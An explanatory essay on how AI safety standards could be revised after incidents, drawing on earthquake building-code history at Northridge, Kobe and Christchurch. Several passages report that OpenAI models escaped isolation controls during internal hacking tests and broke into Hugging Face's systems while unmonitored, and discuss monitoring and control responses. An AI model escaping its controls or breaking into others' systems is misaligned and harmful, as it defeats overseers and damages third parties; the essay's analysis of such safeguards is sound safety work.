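# How AI safety standards should be revised after incidents: lessons from earthquake building codes

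## What does a safety standard assume about the hazard?

A safety standard is a set of rules that builders or operators follow so that something dangerous does no more harm than society has agreed to accept. In earthquake-prone regions, for example, a building code sets how much shaking a building must withstand. Developers and governments have written most standards for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, and they are already revising some after failures. Earthquake engineers have far more practice at this. They have rewritten building codes many times after earthquakes exposed mistakes, notably after those at Northridge in California (1994), Kobe in Japan (1995) and Christchurch in New Zealand (2010 to 2011).

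Every safety standard relies on an estimate of how likely and how strong a hazard is. The hazard is the dangerous event or capability itself, apart from any safeguards against it. An incident is an event that causes harm or shows that a safeguard has failed, including a near miss. It may reveal that the estimate was wrong, or it may reveal another problem, such as a bad rule or a builder who ignored a good one. The right fix depends on the cause.

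### Demand and capacity

Seismic design compares demand with capacity. Demand is the shaking that engineers expect at the site, and the forces and movements it would impose on the building. The site mostly determines demand. According to *What is earthquake hazard?*, a guide from the US Geological Survey, it depends on the size, location and frequency of likely earthquakes, and on the ground the waves pass through, since soft soil amplifies shaking. Capacity is how much demand the building can take before it reaches a given state of damage. It depends on the building's strength, stiffness and ductility, which is the ability to bend out of shape without losing strength.

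A building has a different capacity for each way it can fail. USGS asks designers to consider how much shaking would make the building sway so much that people stop work; how much would crack partitions and bring down ceiling fixtures; how much would permanently bend the frame, forcing the owner to make expensive repairs or abandon the building; and how much would make it collapse. Each level of shaking has its own annual probability. If one of those probabilities is unacceptably high, the designer has to change the design.

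Building codes allow more damage in stronger, rarer shaking. According to STRUCTURE magazine, an American journal for structural engineers, the US rules aim for people to be able to reoccupy an ordinary home or office at once after shaking that comes about every 50 years, get out alive after shaking that comes about every 500 years, and find the building still standing after shaking that comes about every 2,500 years. Hospitals and fire stations must do one step better at each level, and engineers design them for forces 50 per cent higher. The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission's *Interim Report* (2011) explains that New Zealand's rules follow the same idea with two "limit states". The serviceability limit state requires a building to remain usable after shaking it will probably experience once or twice in its life. The ultimate limit state requires it to protect the people inside in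 a major earthquake.

Building codes accept some earthquake damage for two reasons. First, preventing all damage would mean paying, in every building, for strength that most of them will never use. Second, damage in planned places helps a conventional building survive. Engineers choose spots in the frame, typically near the ends of beams, where the steel reinforcement will stretch in a violent earthquake, and they make everything around those spots stronger. The stretching damages the steel, but it lets the frame bend there instead of snapping somewhere else.

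The seismologist Lucy Jones, quoted in STRUCTURE magazine, objects to this trade-off. She calls the result "disposable buildings" and estimates that adding 1 per cent to the construction cost would make a building 50 per cent stronger. The magazine responds that much of the danger to life and property comes from older, weaker buildings, which a stricter code for new ones would not affect, and that a sound building is little use without water and power. That response is right about deaths, but it does less to address Jones's concern that an earthquake could leave a city full of buildings nobody can use.

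### What "once in 475 years" means

To choose a level of demand, engineers need to know how often each level of shaking occurs at a site. An analyst lists the possible earthquakes, multiplies each one's yearly rate by the probability that it would push the shaking at the site above a chosen level, and adds up the results.

A hypothetical site has two faults. The first ruptures every 200 years on average, and each rupture has a 20 per cent chance of causing shaking above the chosen level, which contributes 0.001 exceedances a year. The second ruptures every 1,000 years on average, and each rupture has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, which contributes 0.0009. The total is 0.0019 a year, or once in about 526 years. Repeating the calculation for many levels of shaking gives a hazard curve, from which the analyst can read the level of shaking for any exceedance rate.

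Codes and maps usually state the rate in another form, as a probability over 50 years. A common choice is the shaking that has a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded in that time. To convert this into a return period, the average time between events of at least a given strength, let *r* be the number of exceedances expected per year. Over 50 years the expected number is 50*r*. If events arrive at random and at a constant average rate (statisticians call this a Poisson process), the probability of seeing none at all is e^(−50*r*). A 10 per cent chance of at least one exceedance is a 90 per cent chance of none, so:

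e^(−50*r*) = 0.90

50*r* = −ln 0.90 = 0.10536

*r* = 0.002107 per year

1/*r* = 474.6 years

USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201* gives the same figure. The same calculation converts a 5 per cent chance in 50 years to a return period of about 975 years, and a 2 per cent chance to about 2,475 years.

A 475-year return period is a long-run average, which people easily mistake for a timetable. The chance of at least one exceedance in any 475 years is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 per cent, and two in one decade would be unlucky but possible. USGS notes that the 10 per cent probability gave values similar to those already in use in California in the 1970s; it did not come from a theory of how safe a building ought to be. In the eastern United States the same probability gave values too low to be useful, and about 5 per cent worked better.

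The calculation also assumes a constant rate. This treats events as independent, so analysts remove aftershocks from the earthquake record before they estimate the rate. It also makes the chance of a big earthquake next year the same whether the last one was a year ago or three centuries ago. USGS's *Time-Dependent Earthquake Probability Maps* contrasts this with renewal models, in which the probability depends on the time since the last event, but still calls the constant-rate model a reasonable basis for building codes. A group of New Zealand engineers and scientists discussed the difference between the two in *Seismic Risk and Building Regulation in New Zealand* (2020), published by MBIE, the ministry responsible for building rules. They pointed out that a performance target has to specify whether it means "any 50-year period" or "the next 50 years", because the two are different.

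A standard for a growing hazard goes out of date even if every number in it was right on the day it was written. Suppose the yearly rate started at the same 0.0021 but doubled every year. The expected number of events over *T* years would be 0.0021 × (2^*T* − 1)/ln 2, which would reach 0.105, the whole 50-year allowance, in a little over five years. The doubling is only an illustration, and nobody has measured such a rate for AI.

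### What counts as an AI safety standard

In late 2026, the rules for advanced AI come from three sources. The most detailed are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes its own rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its version the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards.

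OpenAI's top threshold for hacking is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. As with demand and capacity in building design, the model's ability sets the demand and the safeguards have to match it. But the definition has no counterpart to the return period, because it describes what a model can do without estimating how often harm would follow.

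A company can also rewrite its own framework whenever it likes. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was doing so because its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

Technical standards are the second source. Standards bodies and government institutes write them, and companies adopt them voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. Examples include ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

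The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models and gives technical standards some legal force, since a company that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A law must also define whom it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, discusses thresholds based on the computing used to train a model or on its number of users. It advises lawmakers to plan for changing both the measure and the threshold value.

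AI developers do not yet have a common safety code. As recently as 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a "starting point" for shared safety standards.

Criteria in all these documents, and in building codes, can be described as prescriptive or performance-based. A prescriptive criterion specifies how to build or run something. OpenAI's new requirement that monitoring software sample every token (a word fragment that a model reads or writes) is an example. A performance-based criterion specifies the required result and leaves the method open. Constantin reports that the same software is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and a duty to do so would be performance-based.

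Real systems often mix the two. New Zealand's Building Code sets required results, but the ministry also publishes detailed methods, and a local authority must approve a design that follows them.

### Three kinds of change

An estimate of the hazard can go out of date because people learn more about the hazard, because the hazard itself changes, or because more people and property become exposed to it, and Christchurch has an example of each.

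On 4 September 2010 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck the region on a previously unknown fault. The fault was ancient, so the earthquake revealed a hazard that already existed. One such discovery may change the hazard estimate less than one would expect. A fault that ruptures every 10,000 years adds at most 0.0001 to the yearly rate, which at the invented site above would shorten the return period from 526 years to 500. The discovery matters more as evidence that the estimate may be missing other faults too.

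A similar surprise came in AI in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, as reported by Constantin, it had underestimated what the model could do. The model already had that ability before the break-in, and OpenAI raised its estimate afterwards.

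The danger itself can also change. GNS Science, the state's earth-science institute, told the Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission that the many aftershocks following the first Christchurch shocks had raised the region's hazard above its normal level, and that there was a slight chance of another earthquake as large as the first. The matching case in AI is Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026 as the first of its models to meet the Critical threshold for hacking. A model with a new level of ability is a new hazard, however well the developer understood the earlier ones. But it is harder in AI than in geology to separate a change in the hazard from a change in what people know about it. Astra's ability was new, but OpenAI at first judged only that the model might reach the threshold, and the announcement date depended on what further tests showed.

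A hazard shift is a change in the hazard a standard must meet, either because the danger has changed or because the old estimate was wrong. Growth in the number of people and buildings exposed to a hazard is not a hazard shift. The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission observed that the fault behind the deadliest Christchurch earthquake, in February 2011, ruptures only about once in 10,000 years, and happened to do so when a dense population lived nearby. The same rupture in 1800 would have been the same hazard, but there were no office blocks for it to damage.

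A hospital group might connect an existing AI model to its patient records, or an AI product might grow from a thousand users to a hundred million. The model's abilities would stay the same, but a given failure would do far more harm. This is a good argument for the thresholds based on the number of users that Bommasani and colleagues discuss. A threshold based on training compute cannot reflect this growth, because that compute was used before the model had any users.

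### Five readings of an incident

Investigators can explain an incident in five ways: the hazard was underestimated, the rule was flawed, someone broke the rule, the system was older than the rule, or the event was within the risk society had accepted. More than one explanation may be true, and each calls for a different response.

If the hazard was underestimated, standard-setters need to raise the demand in the standard and then recheck everything that relied on the old figure. OpenAI's first move after the break-in was to raise the demand in this way, by making the new monitoring compulsory in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for every model at or above the level of Sol, one of its earlier models. According to Constantin, this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing required.

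A structure can also fail because the rule itself was flawed, even though the builder complied and the demand may have been no worse than expected. In the Northridge earthquake, many steel-frame joints of a type that the code had approved in advance turned out to be defective. Raising the design forces would have made the frames stronger but left the defective joint in use. Correcting a flawed rule requires finding the mechanism of failure and replacing the method.

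When someone has broken a sound rule, inspection and penalties help more than new text, which adds costs for those who were already complying and can be ignored by those who were not. STRUCTURE magazine describes a mild form of the problem: US codes already cover ceilings, sprinklers and ducts, but these parts often get less engineering attention and less inspection than the frame. There is still a case for changing the rule. The New Zealand group whose report MBIE published saw a "compelling argument" for a code that accounts for some failure to comply, so that the predicted death rate includes badly built buildings as well as good ones. An AI standard that assumes every developer will follow it perfectly likewise leaves out the risk from those who don't.

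Sometimes the current standard is adequate, but the system that failed never had to meet it. The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission attributed 42 deaths in the February 2011 earthquake to the full or partial collapse of unreinforced masonry buildings, which are old brick and stone buildings without steel in their walls. New Zealand had about 4,000 of them before the earthquakes. They are legacy systems, made under an earlier standard and still in use. A better code for new buildings doesn't protect the people inside them or on the pavement outside. Legacy systems need a retrofit, a change that brings them closer to the current standard. The Commission wanted owners to start by bracing parapets and tying roofs to walls. According to STRUCTURE magazine, compulsory retrofits in the United States fall outside the usual scope of building codes and need a separate state or local law.

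The last possible explanation is that the standard worked as intended. If a code accepts a 10 per cent chance in 50 years that shaking will exceed the design level, that will happen in some places. The technical response is then to leave the standard unchanged, but the public may decide, after seeing the result, that it wants a different trade-off between risk and cost. After the Christchurch earthquakes, insurers and owners wrote off many commercial buildings and several thousand homes as too expensive to repair, although, according to MBIE, these had met the objective of protecting life. Engineers can estimate what a stricter target would cost, but choosing one is a political decision, and the New Zealand group objected to leaving such choices to standards committees. An AI developer can say an incident fell within the risk it accepted only if it stated that risk beforehand, which is hard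 to do if its framework gives no rates.

When an event exceeds the design level, an underestimated hazard and an accepted risk can look identical at first. A single event is weak evidence for telling them apart. Suppose 20 cities are far enough apart to count as independent, and each has a correctly estimated 10 per cent chance of an event that exceeds its design level within 50 years. The chance that at least one of them has such an event is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. Now suppose a critic claims that the true rate in one particular city is five times the official one. If so, the chance of an exceedance there within 50 years is 41 per cent instead of 10. Seeing one therefore raises the odds of the critic's claim against the official estimate by a factor of about four, which is enough to take the claim seriously but not to settle the argument.

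Repeated events are stronger evidence against a hazard estimate than a single event only if they are independent. At some recording sites in central Christchurch, shaking from the three largest earthquakes exceeded the code's most stringent design levels at certain frequencies. Three independent exceedances in nine months would have shown that the official hazard estimate was too low, but these earthquakes belonged to one sequence, in which the first made the others more likely. Investigators therefore had to examine the causes, such as the unmapped faults and the soil, as well as the number of exceedances.

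The explanations can overlap, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI left the model unmonitored because it had underestimated it, which points to a wrong estimate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also describes models that got out despite existing controls, which points to inadequate controls. This happened during tests that the company ran with reduced safeguards to measure the full danger, which points to a risk it took on purpose. Better monitoring would catch the next escape sooner, but it would not strengthen the isolation or settle how much risk such a test may carry.

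## How was the steel-frame rule that failed at Northridge replaced?

Most of the steel joints that cracked in the Northridge earthquake followed the building code, and engineers had trusted that type of joint for more than twenty years. The magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck the San Fernando Valley, north-west of central Los Angeles, on 17 January 1994. It killed around 60 people and did up to $50 billion of damage, according to the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Building Code Lessons From the 1994 Northridge Earthquake*. No welded steel frame collapsed, but inspectors found brittle cracks in so many that code officials withdrew the rule for the standard joint within eight months. Engineers needed until 2000 to work out a full replacement.

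### A joint meant to bend

A steel moment frame resists sideways shaking through stiff joints between its beams and columns, so it needs no diagonal braces or solid walls. Its beams are I-shaped, with a flat flange at top and bottom and an upright web between. In the standard joint, welds fused both flanges to the face of the column, and bolts held the web to a plate on the column. As the building sways, one flange pulls on its weld while the other pushes, and then they swap.

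Engineers expected the steel at the end of the beam to yield, which means stretching permanently while still carrying its load. They believed this would let the joint rotate by 0.015 to 0.02 radians (about one degree) without losing much strength, according to *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, a history that Reis and Bonowitz wrote for FEMA in 2000. The code relied on that belief. The 1988 edition of the Uniform Building Code, the model code that California used, let engineers design these frames for one-twelfth of the force that a building would have to resist if it did not yield. Other safety margins made up part of the difference, but the frame still depended on yielding at its joints.

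After the earthquake, inspectors found cracks where they had expected bent steel. Most began at the weld between the column and the beam's bottom flange. Some went through the weld, some tore a piece out of the column, and a few ran all the way across the column. Some buildings had cracks even though their frames had hardly begun to yield.

Kaufmann, Fisher and colleagues (1997), in *Failure Analysis of Welded Steel Moment Frames Damaged in the Northridge Earthquake*, examined 16 fractured joints from five buildings. In every case they traced the crack to the root of the weld, where the molten metal had not fully fused with the column. The weld metal also had very low toughness, which is a material's resistance to the spread of a crack. A simplified textbook formula shows why the combination was dangerous. For a shallow crack at the edge of a plate, the stress at which it runs is about

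σ = *K* / (1.12 √(π*a*))

where *K* is the toughness and *a* is the depth of the crack. Kaufmann and colleagues estimated the toughness at 44 to 65 MPa√m. With a flaw a quarter of an inch (6.35 mm) deep, the weld would break at a stress of between 278 and 411 megapascals. The beams of the early 1990s yielded at about 338, the figure that Wu, El-Tawil and McCormick (2020), in *Influence of Seismic Design Evolution on the Seismic Collapse Behavior and Losses*, took from a survey of real steel. So a weld at the lower end of the range would snap before the beam started to bend. The specified minimum for that steel was only 248 megapascals. Mills had begun to make it from recycled scrap, which made it stronger, and the extra strength in the beam put more stress on the weld.

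Bad workmanship contributed to the damage. The welder often sat on top of the beam and had to stop and restart the weld at the web, and a steel strip left under the weld hid its root from inspectors. Reis and Bonowitz found poor welding in too many buildings to call it an anomaly. But the rules allowed the strip to stay in place, and the specification for the usual welding wire set no minimum toughness. A rule is flawed if its standard joint works only when the welding is exceptionally good, even if better welders would have prevented some of the damage.

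### How thin the evidence was

The joint owed its reputation largely to laboratory tests that Egor Popov and R. M. Stephen published in 1972. In *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames*, Hamburger credits these tests with making it the standard in the western United States. Hamburger later directed the writing of the guidelines that replaced it. All the specimens rotated by at least 0.02 radians, enough to pass by the expectations of the time, but four of the five with bolted webs eventually fractured suddenly.

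Engineers then applied the results to much larger beams. Welding joints on site was expensive, so designers used fewer joints and bigger beams. According to Reis and Bonowitz, no test programme before Northridge had used a beam deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot. Many of the joints that broke had beams 30 or 36 inches deep, weighing up to 300 pounds per foot. After the earthquake, two researchers compared 91 test specimens and found that deeper beams could bend less before failing.

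The later tests should have caused more alarm than they did. In 1985 Popov's team tested eight half-size joints for a 47-storey tower. Only two avoided a brittle failure, and only three rotated by more than the 0.02 radians the team considered essential, yet the team concluded that it had verified the design. In 1988 researchers compared 18 specimens with the rotation expected in a severe earthquake and found that 11 either fell short or barely reached it. They blamed poor fabrication for six of those and judged well-made joints adequate. In December 1993, a month before the earthquake, Michael Engelhardt and A. S. Husain reported that only one of their eight specimens had reached the target, and they called for a careful review of design practice. Popov said after the earthquake that he "wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were". The researchers had described the fractures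 in their papers, but each team tended to explain away its own.

Earthquakes had provided even less evidence. Reis and Bonowitz count fewer than a dozen welded frames inspected closely after the 1964 Alaska, 1971 San Fernando and 1985 Mexico City earthquakes combined. Fireproofing and wall finishes hid the joints, and engineers were busy with concrete buildings that had visibly failed. The 1971 shaking was also light at most of the Los Angeles towers studied. One 16-storey building in the San Fernando Valley was considered undamaged that year after a peak ground acceleration of 0.15 *g* (15 per cent of gravity). In 1994 the estimated peak at the same site was 0.38 *g*, and about a fifth of the joints in the building's north-south frames were damaged.

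There were also warnings in real buildings before Northridge. After the 1971 earthquake, inspectors found cracked welds in two 52-storey towers under construction in Los Angeles, and a report that year called the possibility of such cracks in other buildings "disquieting". Experts still disagree about how much the earthquake contributed to the cracks. The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, near San Francisco, damaged joints in at least five buildings, but engineers found most of the damage only when Northridge prompted them to look. In one six-storey building beside the bay, people noticed minor cracks in the finishes in 1989, but nobody examined the steel until 1996, when inspectors found 107 damaged connections. Hamburger writes that engineers did not understand the few fractures they had seen before Northridge and did not publicize them.

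Engineers came to treat the lack of reported damage as evidence that the steel frames were safe. Until 1990, the California engineers' design guide described these frames as "believed to be a proven, reliably ductile structural system".

The 1988 code then made it harder to use any other joint. Hamburger describes the standard joint as compulsory unless an engineer could prove that another would perform adequately, and even then the alternative had to resist forces 25 per cent higher. Reis and Bonowitz quote slightly softer wording, that the standard joint "may be considered to be adequate", but the practical effect was much the same. A designer needed no evidence to use the standard joint but had to justify any substitute, and the bolted alternative already cost about twice as much.

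### From suspension to a new rule

Welding contractors found some of the first fractures in buildings still under construction. At Santa Clarita City Hall, a broken bolt fell on the head of an engineer who had opened a ceiling to inspect it.

The old rule stayed in force for six months after the earthquake. The City of Los Angeles tightened its welding requirements in March 1994, but builders kept using the joint in new frames because building departments had neither the authority nor the data to stop them. On 21 July the city council gave its building department emergency powers. Los Angeles County suspended the joint on 25 July, and the city followed on 1 August. On 14 September the International Conference of Building Officials, which published the Uniform Building Code, removed the joint from that model code. Designers then had to support a proposed connection with tests that bent it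 back and forth. California also passed a law allowing its building standards commission to adopt emergency rules outside the normal cycle.

This stage was the most disruptive for designers. Hamburger says the testing requirement made new welded frames impractical. Building departments hesitated to approve designs because there was no agreed pass mark. Projects on tight schedules had no time for tests, and a failed test could mean a redesign that ended the project. Many developers switched to other structural systems. By late 1996 engineers could cite successful tests, but many of these had used very heavy beams, and engineers who relied on them had to use the same beam sizes. Some firms developed and patented their own connections, which others had to pay to use.

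The tests were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The rule eventually required two or three matching tests, and Reis and Bonowitz object that this ignored reliability, as engineers had done before the earthquake. A type of joint that fails one time in three would still pass two independent tests with a probability of (2/3)², or 44 per cent, and three tests with a probability of 30 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of joints fail would take 299 tests without a failure. No developer could pay for that many, so the new rule also had to rely on an understanding of why joints break.

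Three engineering and research organisations had formed the SAC Joint Venture in mid-1994 to provide that understanding, and FEMA supplied most of the money. Meanwhile, engineers repairing buildings had little guidance. Those interviewed for its *Lessons from Inspection, Evaluation, Repair and Construction of Welded Steel Moment Frames* said they were relying on judgement and common sense, without enough test data to support their repairs. Inspecting one connection typically cost $800 to $1,200, and repairing one cost $3,000 to $20,000, not counting lost rent or asbestos removal. Engineers also faced lawsuits. The owners of one damaged building in Santa Monica sued its structural engineer, the contractor, the steel fabricator, the inspector and later the maker of the welding wire. The defendants settled for a total of $11.5 million.

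The interim guidelines, FEMA 267, came out in August 1995, 19 months after the earthquake. A committee of ten experts wrote them, drawing on a first round of tests and building surveys. They covered inspection, repair and new construction, and FEMA says they became the de facto standard for repairs. They gave designers a common procedure, but SAC issued two major revisions while the research continued (Mahin, Malley and colleagues, 2000, *Overview of a Program for Reduction of Earthquake Hazards*), so firms could not assume that a method accepted one year would still be accepted the next.

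The second phase of research began in September 1995 and comprised nearly 100 studies. Hamburger puts the cost of the whole programme at $12 million. Researchers tested more than 120 full-scale joints and concluded that the old joint had failed for several reasons at once, including its shape, its weld metal and the difficulty of inspecting it. Some of the remedies were simple, such as using tougher weld metal and removing the steel strip under the bottom weld. In another, the reduced beam section, the fabricator weakens the beam by trimming its flanges a short distance from the column. The beam then yields there before the stress at the weld becomes high enough to break it.

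SAC published its final recommendations in 2000 as a series of FEMA documents. FEMA 350 covered new buildings, FEMA 351 upgrades to existing ones, FEMA 352 inspection and repair after an earthquake, and FEMA 353 the quality of materials and welding. FEMA 354, *A Policy Guide to Steel Moment-Frame Construction* (2000), gave owners and officials an explanation of the risks, and the six FEMA 355 reports set out the technical evidence. Code bodies still had to turn these recommendations into rules.

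The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) replaced the rule for new joints with a standard called AISC 358, which had appeared by 2005. It lists "prequalified" connections that designers can use without further tests if they stay within the stated limits. The 2016 edition covered nine, each with a step-by-step design procedure, according to Modern Steel Construction's *2016 AISC Prequalified Seismic Moment Connection Standard Available for Free Download* (2016). AISC's *Prequalified Connections for Special and Intermediate Steel Moment Frames for Seismic Applications* (2022) lists eleven. The main drawback for designers is now a loss of freedom, because a joint outside the list or its limits still needs tests, and several of the listed joints are commercial products.

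The list restored the convenience of the 1988 rule, but with a choice of joints and firmer evidence for them. It includes a joint much like the discredited one, but with the web welded to the column instead of bolted.

### How many buildings were damaged?

Published counts of damaged steel-frame buildings range from about a dozen to more than 200. In 1994 an early industry report put the number at "perhaps as many as a dozen". SAC Joint Venture's *Project Description* gives over 200. Kaufmann and colleagues say more than 100, while Hamburger reports visible fractures in more than 20 buildings and suspect ultrasonic readings in well over 100.

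Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Inspectors tested welds with ultrasound, which reflects off gaps in the metal, and at first they recorded small flaws at the root of the weld as earthquake damage. Researchers later concluded that these flaws dated from construction. Until then, the flaws had made up about two thirds of the reported damage, and some buildings had been classed as badly damaged because of these flaws alone. Some people also apparently mistook lists of buildings awaiting inspection for lists of damaged ones.

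Reis and Bonowitz say the figure of over 200 is unsupported and the true number is probably about 100. They found connection damage in 90 of the 155 buildings that had a reasonably thorough inspection. Only three had damage in more than half of the connections inspected. They judged that at most four or five of the 155 would have counted as hazardous under the 2000 guidelines. More damage may have gone undetected downtown, where many of the tallest steel buildings stand, because Los Angeles did not require inspections there.

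Under this reinterpretation, the ultrasonic readings had overstated the earthquake damage, but they had also revealed a widespread defect that inspectors missed during construction. All 16 fractures that Kaufmann and colleagues studied had started at flaws of this kind. Reis and Bonowitz estimate that about 15 per cent of the existing welded connections in greater Los Angeles still contain such flaws, and in 2000 researchers had not settled how much the flaws matter.

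### A separate correction to the hazard estimate

Northridge also led engineers to revise their estimates of ground shaking. Close to a fault, the ground can move in one or two large pulses, which damage a building more than the same energy spread over many small cycles. The 1997 Uniform Building Code therefore added near-fault factors, which raised design forces for sites near active faults. Wu and colleagues link this change to the heavy damage around the epicentre.

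This hazard shift was a separate problem from the defective joint. Some joints broke in buildings where the shaking was weaker than the design level, and detailed studies of individual buildings found that the earthquake had not subjected the joints to large rotations. Higher design forces might even have made matters worse if designers had responded with deeper beams, which can bend less. Engineers needed ground-motion records to correct for the hazard and evidence from broken welds to correct the joint.

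### Did the emergency rule stop sound construction?

Replacing the old joint took four overlapping stages: officials suspended it, SAC issued interim guidance, researchers investigated the causes, and standards bodies settled on new rules. This order makes sense because officials can suspend a rule as soon as they have good reason to think it unreliable, but to write its replacement they need to know why it failed and what works instead. If Los Angeles had waited for that knowledge, builders could have gone on using the defective joint until 2000.

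A strong objection to an emergency rule is that it can block buildings that would have been safe. The damage counts that circulated in 1994 were inflated, and no one died because of a broken joint. Later modelling also suggests that the danger to life was limited. Wu and colleagues simulated four-storey frames and found that brittle welds had only a modest effect on how much shaking it took to bring a frame down, but a large effect on economic and social losses. Some of the buildings that developers put up instead may have been no safer. The engineers SAC interviewed now considered a well-designed building with concrete shear walls safer than a welded steel frame, but most still thought the steel frame safer than a building with "tilt-up" walls, which builders cast flat and lift into place.

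Even so, the suspension was the right decision given what officials knew at the time. The joint had failed repeatedly in laboratories, the first repairs tested did no better, and every new frame that used it could have left its owner with an expensive problem. The suspension was also fairly narrow. It withdrew automatic approval from one joint and left designers free to use braced steel frames, concrete walls or a connection that had passed tests.

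The avoidable harm came from requiring tests without saying what counted as a pass. The model building code changed in September 1994, and some of the first acceptance criteria came from California's Division of the State Architect in March 1995. Officials could have kept the protection and shortened the freeze by publishing even a provisional pass mark with the suspension and arranging for firms to share their test results. Similarly, if a model escapes an isolation method that an AI developer's framework accepts for dangerous tests, the developer has enough reason to suspend that method at once. Its staff also need to know what evidence would allow testing to resume.

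Lessons drawn in an emergency can also outlast the evidence for them. Inspectors found some of the first damage in a building with very few rigid connections per floor, which helped to persuade code writers to add a redundancy factor to the 1997 code. For a typical low-rise office, the factor meant about 12 to 16 rigid connections in each direction on every floor. When Reis and Bonowitz reviewed the fuller damage data, they found no useful link between redundancy and damage. The factor may still have been worthwhile for other reasons, such as a general trend towards fewer load-bearing parts in all kinds of buildings. But the early Northridge findings no longer supported it, and code writers would have needed to go back and check them against the later data.

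## Did Japan's newer building code work at Kobe?

On 17 January 1995, exactly a year after Northridge, an earthquake beneath Kobe, a port city west of Osaka, tested two earlier revisions of Japan's building code. It had a magnitude of 6.9 and killed more than 6,000 people (Chung, Ballantyne and colleagues, 1996, *The January 17, 1995 Hyogoken-Nanbu (Kobe) Earthquake*). Few concrete buildings designed under the 1981 rules collapsed, while many from before 1971 did. Steel buildings had a more mixed record, because welded joints broke about as often in new ones as in old ones.

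### What changed in 1971 and 1981

Japan's Building Standard Law dates from 1950. Under its original rules, engineers designed a concrete building up to 16 metres tall to resist a sideways force equal to 20 per cent of its weight. In *Lessons Learned from the Kobe Earthquake*, Muguruma, Nishiyama and Watanabe trace both later changes to particular earthquakes.

The 1968 Tokachi-oki earthquake broke many concrete columns in shear. A column that fails this way splits along a diagonal crack and can suddenly stop carrying the floors above it. Steel hoops around the column's vertical bars hold the concrete together, but older columns had them only every 20 to 30 centimetres. From 1971, the rules required a hoop at least every 10 centimetres near the ends of a column and every 15 centimetres elsewhere.

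In 1978 the Miyagiken-oki earthquake brought down five concrete buildings and severely damaged more than ten. Engineers began to study why lopsided buildings twist, and why buildings collapse at a "soft" ground floor, where shops or parking replace walls. The 1981 revision of the building code split design into two phases.

The first phase deals with an earthquake that may strike a few times in a building's life. The building must come through undamaged, and no storey may lean by more than 1/200 of its height. The second phase deals with a severe earthquake that may strike once. Damage is then acceptable but collapse is not, so the engineer works out how much sideways force each storey can take before it gives way. For the ground floor of a low building in the zone with the highest design forces, the minimum is:

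required strength = *D* × *F* × *W*

*W* is the weight of the building. *D* depends on ductility and ranges from 0.3 for a frame that can bend a long way to 0.55 for a building that relies mainly on walls or braces. *F* is a penalty for an uneven shape, from 1.0 for a regular building to 2.25 for a very irregular one. A regular, ductile frame therefore needs a strength of 0.3*W*. A brittle frame with a *D* of 0.45 and a very flexible ground floor, for which *F* is 1.5, needs 0.675*W*, more than twice as much.

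### Damage by period of construction

In *Building Codes and Tradeoffs for Earthquake Risk Reduction*, Maki and Hayashi used property-tax records to compare buildings of different ages in Nishinomiya, a city between Kobe and Osaka. They started each period about a year after a new rule took effect, to allow for construction time. "Total" and "half" collapse are administrative grades of damage.

| Period of construction | Steel and concrete, total collapse | Steel and concrete, half collapse | Wooden, total collapse | Wooden, half collapse |
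|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1960 | 3% | 12% | 53% | 20% |
| 1960–71 | 18% | 22% | 41% | 26% |
| 1972–81 | 5% | 27% | 23% | 26% |
| 1982–93 | 1% | 9% | 7% | 16% |

Wooden houses matter most for the death toll. According to *兵庫県南部地震による建築物の被害* (角陸 and 横田, 1995), a report on the building damage, the police found that collapsing houses and falling furniture had crushed or suffocated 89 per cent of the dead. In Nishinomiya, wooden houses from each period did better than those from the period before.

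Steel and concrete buildings did not improve as steadily. Those from the 1960s collapsed far more often than older ones, and Maki and Hayashi suggest that the rules were the cause. Before the 1959 amendment, engineers had to keep stresses below half the level at which the material would permanently deform; afterwards they could let stresses reach that level. Concrete schools show the same pattern. In *鉄筋コンクリート建物における構造関係規定の変遷と被災度の関係*, a study of how school damage varied with the rules, 中村 and 芳村 point out that the closer hoops required from 1971 explain why later schools did better, but not why the oldest ones did. They found that columns with less vertical steel tended to suffer more damage. A revision can evidently make buildings weaker, and in this case the weakness became clear only in an earthquake decades later.

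The tax records have flaws. A single housing complex could contain 800 buildings, enough to distort the figures for a year. The records also list 39 per cent of the oldest steel and concrete buildings as undamaged but only 3 per cent of the newest, which is hard to explain by engineering. The collapse figures are probably more reliable than those for lower grades of damage.

Newer concrete buildings also fared better in surveys of Kobe itself. In Chuo, the central ward, 18 concrete buildings from before 1971 collapsed or were severely damaged, compared with two from 1971 to 1981, and no later one collapsed. However, Muguruma and colleagues report these as counts, which mean little without the number of buildings of each age in the ward.

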